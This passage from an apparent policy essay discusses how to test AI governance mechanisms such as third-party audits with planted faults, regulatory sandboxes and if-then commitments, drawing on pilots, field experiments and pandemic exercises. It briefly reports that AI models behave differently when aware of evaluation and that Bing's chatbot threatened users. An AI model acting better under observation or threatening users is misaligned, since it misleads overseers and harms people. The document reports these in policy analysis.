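The clustering test would be weak at first. Duflo and colleagues could see the pattern clearly because they had more than 13,000 readings from audit reports, whereas a developer releases only a few major models a year. Planted faults would produce a result much sooner.

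A report that finds no serious problems would be weak evidence either way, since we would expect one from good assessors at a safe company and from bad assessors at any company. Redactions alone wouldn't show failure either, but we should become more suspicious if they mostly remove evidence behind unfavourable findings. The assessors' right to describe what they had to leave out lets outsiders look for that pattern.

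*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish their findings. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but it makes the results harder to interpret unless the report includes the assessors' initial findings. Otherwise, a company that hurriedly repaired twenty faults would look the same as one that never had them.

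### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, firms try new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential one for financial products in 2016. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) said that about three-quarters of the first group of firms completed their tests and about 90 percent of those were moving towards a wider launch. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering.

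These figures suggest that the sandbox helped firms, which was one of its main purposes. They provide little evidence about whether customers were better protected. The regulator chose firms it thought were ready to test, so we would expect many of them to succeed with or without a sandbox.

The EU AI Act extends the idea to AI. Its original text required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding one at EU level from 2028. Spain selected twelve high-risk systems for an early pilot in 2025.

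A sandbox under the EU AI Act can produce evidence against a product, because the authority can stop a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. It is much less likely to produce evidence against the Act itself. One of the sandbox's stated aims is "evidence-based regulatory learning", but the Act doesn't require a comparison group or specify what result would show that a rule doesn't work. The Act also protects firms from its fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This is a sensible way to encourage firms to take part, but it means a sandbox can't test whether the fines deter anyone.

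A regulator could test fairly cheaply whether the guidance firms get in a sandbox improves compliance. When more firms qualify than the sandbox has room for, the regulator could choose among them by lottery. Two years later, inspectors who don't know which firms took part could check all the firms that qualified for violations. If the firms from the sandbox had just as many violations as the others, the guidance wasn't improving compliance.

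### Why pilots look better than the real thing

Anthropic and OpenAI both volunteered for outside assessment, and developers that volunteer may repair more faults than those that don't. Suppose three of six developers join a pilot and repair 90 percent of the serious faults that auditors find, while the other three would repair only 30 percent. The pilot's repair rate would be 90 percent, but under a law covering all six it would be about 60 percent. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem among the plants because the regulator included every eligible plant.

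People also behave better when they know someone is watching. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their ordinary audits and could switch on their pollution controls for the day, which is why the backchecks were unannounced. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight also affects how AI models behave. Assessors therefore have to worry that both the company and its models are behaving better than usual.

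A short pilot ends before some failures can occur. Six weeks is long enough to show whether assessors can log in and run their tests, but not whether the company will keep inviting them after several critical reports. A new programme also gets attention from journalists and senior managers, who may lose interest by its third year.

Another reason to distrust successful pilots is that we hear about them more often than about failures. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 trials run by two American government nudge units, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points (a 33 percent increase) in the journal trials and by 1.4 points (an 8 percent increase) in the government units' trials.

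DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small trials that can only detect large effects, explains about 70 percent of the sixfold gap between published trials and those run by the government units, whose records included the trials that didn't work. The gap therefore doesn't show that effects shrink by a factor of six when a government takes over. A legislature that reads about one successful audit pilot should ask how many others were run, and discount the result heavily if nobody kept a list.

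An effect found in a pilot sometimes disappears when a government runs the programme. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) studied a plan to give schools an extra teacher on a short-term contract. Earlier trials run by charities had raised pupils' test scores, and the Kenyan government was about to hire 18,000 such teachers. The researchers randomly divided 192 schools into three groups. The charity World Vision hired and managed the extra teacher in one group, the government did so in another, and the third got no extra teacher. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity and not at all under the government.

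The contracts were identical on paper, and differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues point to delays and to political opposition, including from the teachers' union. The government's teachers had more reason to expect permanent jobs, so the threat of losing a short-term contract probably meant less to them.

Because the experiment included both a charity and the government, it could distinguish a design failure from an implementation failure. The design worked when the charity carried it out but failed when the government did. The national programme would have looked promising if only the charity had taken part, and a government-only trial would have made contract teachers look useless.

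Pilots of AI audits mostly resemble the charity's part of the Kenyan experiment. METR and Apollo Research are small groups of specialists who care a great deal about the result, while a national audit agency might have to hire whoever is available. If a government plans to run the audits itself, it should have its own staff do half of the pilot audits and compare the faults that they and the specialists find.

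### Mechanisms that work only at full scale

A pilot can also fail even though the full mechanism would succeed. Suppose one AI company agrees to delay each release by a month while auditors test the model. Its competitors release on time and take its customers, so it leaves the pilot after a year. If every developer had to wait a month, none would lose customers to a faster rival, at least not within the same country, so the company's exit doesn't show that such audits are commercially unworkable.

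Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) measured an effect that a small trial would have missed in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*. They studied a reform that improved how India's rural jobs programme paid its workers. The government introduced it in random order across 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh, with a total rural population of about 19 million. Affected households' earnings rose by 14 percent, and 86 percent of the gain came from work outside the programme. Private employers apparently had to pay more once workers had a better alternative.

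If the researchers had given the reform to a few households in each village, those households would probably have been too few to affect local wages. Any wage increase would also have reached the comparison households. Either way, the trial would have missed most of the benefit.

A similar effect may have made the Gujarat reform look weaker than it was. Lenient auditors could still earn money at plants outside the new system, so they had less reason to change their habits than they would under a statewide rule. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at those outside plants after a surprise backcheck there, which would make the two groups of plants look more alike.

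A failed pilot is weaker evidence against a mechanism that needs everyone to take part, because a pilot with few participants can fail even if the mechanism is sound. If a sound audit rule would fail in a one-company pilot 80 percent of the time, and an unsound one 90 percent of the time, a failure should lower confidence that the rule is sound only from 50 to 47 percent. Such a pilot is hardly worth running as a test of the whole mechanism.

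Supporters could use this argument to excuse any bad result, so they should say before the pilot which links depend on full participation. For AI audits, the effect on competition depends on it, but the auditors' ability to find faults does not. If auditors miss most of the planted faults at one company, there is little reason to expect them to do better at six.

A government can test the links that need full participation by applying the rule to an entire market for a short time. Auditing all six developers for three months would take about as much of the auditors' time as auditing one for eighteen months. The shorter trial would be harder to arrange and would miss problems that develop slowly. But no developer could gain customers by staying out, so if the companies still found the delays intolerable, supporters of the rule could no longer blame competition from unaudited developers.

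## Deciding what to do when a test goes badly

Suppose a government audits all six developers for three months, and the auditors miss most of the faults that a third party planted. Competition between the developers can't explain that result. Supporters of the audit law can respond in four ways.

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the design | The chance that it works is now too low, and nobody knows how to repair it | Drop compulsory audits and try liability instead |
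| Amend it | The test revealed a cause that someone can fix | Give auditors the developers' training records |
| Narrow the claim | The mechanism did part of its job | Keep audits only for weapons risks, where the auditors found the faults |
| Test again | Something went wrong with the test itself | Repeat the trial because a software error hid some files from the auditors |

People rarely ask to repeat a test that gave the result they wanted, so a request for a rerun is more convincing if someone recorded the flaw in the test before the results came out.

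Narrowing a claim is often the honest response. Officials described Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything", a claim they should have narrowed before they needed the strategy. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) that flu was the only disease for which Britain had specific plans at pandemic scale, and that the government virtually abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived. If officials had claimed only to be ready for flu, ministers would have had warning that they had no plan for a coronavirus.

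After a test goes badly, supporters can easily find a narrower claim that fits the results they already have. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding any hidden cluster of chips, whatever the site, and testers hide two clusters at each of five kinds of site. There is a 76 percent chance that the inspectors will find both clusters at one or more kinds of site by luck alone. If this happens at warehouses, supporters may claim that the inspectors are reliable there, but they would need a new trial at warehouses to show it.

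### Telling a real amendment from an excuse

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Karl Popper's account of how evidence refutes theories was too simple. Scientists rarely drop a theory after one failed prediction, and they are often right not to. Lakatos therefore judged a theory by how it changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls this a radical revision of Popper's criterion.

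In a 1970 passage reproduced in *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos accepted a new version of a theory only if it made predictions that the old version did not, and at least some of them came true. He called a series of theories "degenerating" if each change merely explained away the latest failure.

Suppose inspectors find only five of ten hidden clusters, and a supporter of the treaty then adds a clause giving inspectors "sufficient time". The clause protects the treaty from the result but predicts nothing, because after any future miss the supporter can say the time was not sufficient.

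Another supporter notices that most of the missed clusters caused a jump in local electricity use, and proposes giving inspectors the power companies' records. If the supporter is right, inspectors will find at least eight of ten clusters in a new trial, and they will improve at sites connected to the public grid but not at sites with their own generators. If they improve equally at both, the records weren't the reason. The new trial has to use new clusters, since the supporter designed the amendment to fit the old ones.

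Lakatos wanted critics to be patient with young theories, but the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that people can't use a standard with no time limit to decide when to give up on a theory. This is a serious problem for a legislature, which can't wait decades to see whether an idea recovers. It could set its own limit, for example by agreeing to drop the design if a second amended version also fails.

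### When a test is worth the delay

Suppose adopting a sound design would bring a benefit of 100 and adopting an unsound one would do harm of 60, in whatever unit the government uses. Not adopting the design counts as zero. The design has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and the government can use the stronger test from the earlier example, which fails 10 percent of sound designs and 70 percent of unsound ones.

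| Decision | If the design is sound | If it is unsound | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | Gain 100 | Lose 60 | 20 |
| Adopt only after a pass | 90% chance of gaining 100 | 30% chance of losing 60 | 36 |

The second figure is 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 60 = 45 − 9 = 36. The test therefore adds 16, and it is worth running if the losses from the delay and the test total less than that. Even a perfect test would add only 30.

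A test has no value if its result wouldn't change the decision. Here, adopting the design makes sense whenever the chance that it is sound exceeds 37.5 percent, the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal. Failing the weaker test from the earlier example lowers that chance only from 50 to 40 percent. The government should therefore adopt the design whether it passes or fails, and running the test would only delay adoption.

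The same reasoning limits how many times a government should retest a design. Failing the stronger test lowers the chance that the design is sound to 12.5 percent. Passing a second, independent test of the same strength raises it only to 30 percent, which is still too low. A government that keeps testing a design until it passes is likely to accept an unsound one, since an unsound design has a 66 percent chance of passing at least one of three such tests.

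How much is lost by waiting depends on when the benefits arrive. If the gains and losses accumulate evenly over ten years, waiting a year reduces the 36 to 32.4, and a test could take more than four years and still be worth waiting for. But if half of a sound design's benefit comes in the first year, because the danger is greatest then, the value of waiting a year for the test drops to 14.4, and the government should adopt now.

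Governments can sometimes adopt a rule, test it while it is in force, and repeal it if it fails. In the example with even benefits, this is worth 34.4, slightly more than testing first. But testing first is better if the chance that the government would repeal a failed rule is below about 86 percent.

### When the harm could be irreversible

Suppose the test takes a year, and in that year there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that only a sound mechanism already in force would prevent. If we count the catastrophe as a loss of 5,000 and the design has a 50 percent chance of being sound, the expected loss from waiting is 25. That is more than the test's value of 16, so the government should adopt the design untested. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 2.5 and the test is worth running.

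Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think the gravest AI risks are decades away, while others think harm to society as a whole could come within months. Two people who agree about every part of a test can therefore disagree about whether to wait for its results.

A mechanism can also do irreversible harm. Suppose the harm from an unsound treaty would be 600 instead of 60, because a country that gave up its technological lead could never regain it. The treaty would then need an 86 percent chance of being sound to be worth adopting. Passing the stronger test once would raise the chance only to 75 percent, but passing it twice independently would raise it to 90 percent.

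When both choices risk irreversible harm, looking for parts of the mechanism that a government can reverse is more useful than telling it to avoid such harm. For example, countries could locate their AI chips and train inspectors before they agree to limit anything. If the treaty later collapsed, they would have lost some money and secrecy, but they could still resume development where they left off.

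### Who has to prove what

People often disagree about whether supporters of AI regulation must prove that it is needed or opponents must prove that it isn't. The calculation above suggests that the amount of proof required should depend on the stakes. A rule is worth adopting if its chance of working exceeds the loss if it fails divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit if it works. Suppose a requirement to register new models would bring a loss of 2 if it failed and a benefit of 20 if it worked. It would be worth adopting if its chance of working were above about 9 percent, compared with 86 percent for the treaty.

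Many critics want strong evidence before governments act. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047, he said that California's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI are not meaningful, because no past data exist to check them. The investor Martin Casado would keep existing law until we understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.

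Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can delay the rules that would produce the evidence. Companies control much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish the embarrassing parts. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a lack of past disasters can be misleading, noting that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of exploding on each flight would have a 39 percent chance of completing nine safely. Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed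 business interests in AI. Those five should have disclosed their interests, but the interests don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

They mainly propose separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list fifteen goals, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully met nine in February 2025, and the United States had met one.

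Bommasani and colleagues wrote the California report after Newsom's veto, and they describe the same problem as an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international review of AI safety. Acting early may produce useless rules, but waiting may leave society unprepared. They propose counting more kinds of evidence, including simulations and historical cases. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. Like Casado, they want policymakers to focus on the risks that AI adds to those of older technologies. But they also recommend rules that generate evidence, such as incident reporting, so they largely agree with Casper and colleagues on process rules.

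The remaining disagreement is about expensive rules, where the critics have a good case. A licence based on the wrong measure could burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones, and Casper and colleagues concede that the computation used in training can be a poor guide to risk. The 1962 drug law also suggests that strict licensing can slow innovation for decades.

Even process rules can fail to produce evidence. New York's hiring law consists mostly of such rules, and the public has learned very little about hiring software from it. Casper and colleagues call the risk of a little unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is probably right for a registration form but less clear for all fifteen requirements together. A government could find out by recording what the paperwork costs developers and how many serious problems officials learn about only because of it.

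A possible compromise is to agree in advance on the evidence that would trigger a rule. An article in the AI policy publication Transformer recommends these "if-then commitments". For example, if tests showed that a model could replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons, its developer would have to protect it from theft and prevent that use. Companies would face few restrictions until the evidence appeared. The article's author doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises under competitive pressure, and warns that writing a law after the trigger could take another two years. People can also dispute whether a model has reached the trigger, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models showed.

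Having no mechanism is also a policy, and its supporters make predictions too. If they say existing negligence law is enough, they should expect most people injured by an AI system to be able to identify the developer and bring a claim. If they say companies will fix serious problems without a law, outside testers could check this by reporting some serious faults to each developer and counting how many it repairs within 90 days. Opponents of a licence should state these failure conditions as early as its supporters state theirs, so that a bad result can count against having no licence as well as against having one.

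### Why officials ignore unwelcome results

Officials often have reason to avoid learning that a policy has failed. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell observed that politicians promote reforms "as though they were certain to be successful". An honest evaluation can then only embarrass them, so they prefer evaluations whose results they can control. Campbell called such officials "trapped administrators" and gave them mock advice, such as collecting testimonials from grateful participants and comparing the people who finished a training programme with those who dropped out.

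Campbell's main example is Connecticut's crackdown on speeding. Traffic deaths reached a record 324 in 1955, the governor ordered much stricter enforcement, and 284 people died the next year. The governor credited the programme with saving 40 lives. But deaths had always varied from year to year, and a record year is usually followed by a lower one even if nobody does anything. Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some effect, but that at least part of the drop would have happened without it. A law passed after an unusually bad year of AI incidents would look successful for the same reason.

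Campbell wanted politicians to stress how important the problem was instead of how certain they were of their answer. They would propose to try Policy A for five years and switch to Policy B if nothing improved. A senator could present AI licences this way, with compulsory insurance as Policy B, and would still have a plan if the licences failed. But Campbell offered no evidence that voters would reward this, and an opponent could easily portray it as indecision.

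Even when an exercise reveals a problem clearly, officials may not fix it in time. In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists caught a new flu virus in China and spread it around the world. Planners expected it to kill 586,000 Americans, according to *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times report that Pulse Uganda republished.

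HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that HHS, which was supposed to lead the response, had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It also lacked the more than $10 billion it would have needed immediately. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and states didn't know where to send their requests for supplies. Anyone could have confirmed outside the exercise that HHS lacked the legal powers and money.

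COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, the same month as the final report on Crimson Contagion. HHS had only about five months to respond to the exercise, which people often cite as a warning that the government ignored. The White House pointed to an executive order on flu vaccines as a response. HHS officials later said the pandemic had left them no time to act on the recommendations.

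The record of the previous decade is better evidence that officials neglect such findings. In *Biodefense* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 74 biological exercises held between 2009 and 2019. It studied 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks and found the same kinds of problems throughout the period, especially with coordination and information sharing. The agencies did not routinely work together to look for such patterns. GAO could get detailed records for only 42 of the 74 exercises, partly because some agencies had written no report or couldn't find one.

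The problems may have recurred despite attempts to fix them. GAO didn't check what happened to each recommendation, and some of these problems are hard to solve. But staff turnover made learning harder. In January 2017, outgoing officials ran a pandemic exercise for about 30 members of the incoming administration, and almost all of the senior participants had left by the time COVID-19 arrived.

### Making bad results harder to ignore

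Agreeing on failure conditions before a test makes it harder for either side to redefine success afterwards. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that many of the earlier successes depended on choosing the outcome late. Registering failure conditions for a governance mechanism would make a failed test visible, but a government could still decline to act on the result.

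Independent evaluators find more problems than officials who evaluate themselves, at least in the cases described here. New York's Comptroller, for example, found many more potential problems in the hiring audits than the city's own department had. But the department declined to investigate why it received so few complaints. An evaluator without power over budgets or laws has to rely on publicity. In a later essay, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, Campbell also wanted outsiders to have access to the records so they could reanalyse them and publish their disagreements.

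Officials can easily neglect scheduled reviews, even though it is easy to require them by law. Congress required officials to review the national biodefence strategy every two years and revise it as appropriate. The White House published the strategy in 2018 and, according to GAO, updated it in October 2022, more than two years into the pandemic. Britain's Covid inquiry recommended regular national exercises and publication of their findings, and the UK Government (2025) has published updates on its progress with both, so outsiders can at least see which promises are late.

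An expiry date is stronger than a review, because the law ends unless legislators vote to keep it. They may still vote without regard to the evidence. In 2001, Congress gave sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, when researchers still couldn't say whether it had reduced violence. There is little direct evidence that laws with expiry dates turn out better than laws without them.

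A legislature could combine these remedies by letting an audit law expire after five years unless independent evaluators report that auditors found at least eight of ten planted faults. Supporters would then have a strong reason to make the test easy, and opponents to obstruct it. The evaluators would therefore need guaranteed funding and access, and someone other than the agency or the developers should choose the faults.

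Automatic expiry is much riskier for a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. If the treaty lapsed because a review was late or one country blocked the renewal, its members could resume a dangerous race without deciding to. Governments would also know the end date in advance and could plan when to start stockpiling chips. It would be safer to keep the limits in force unless the members agree to end them, although a useless treaty might then last for decades.
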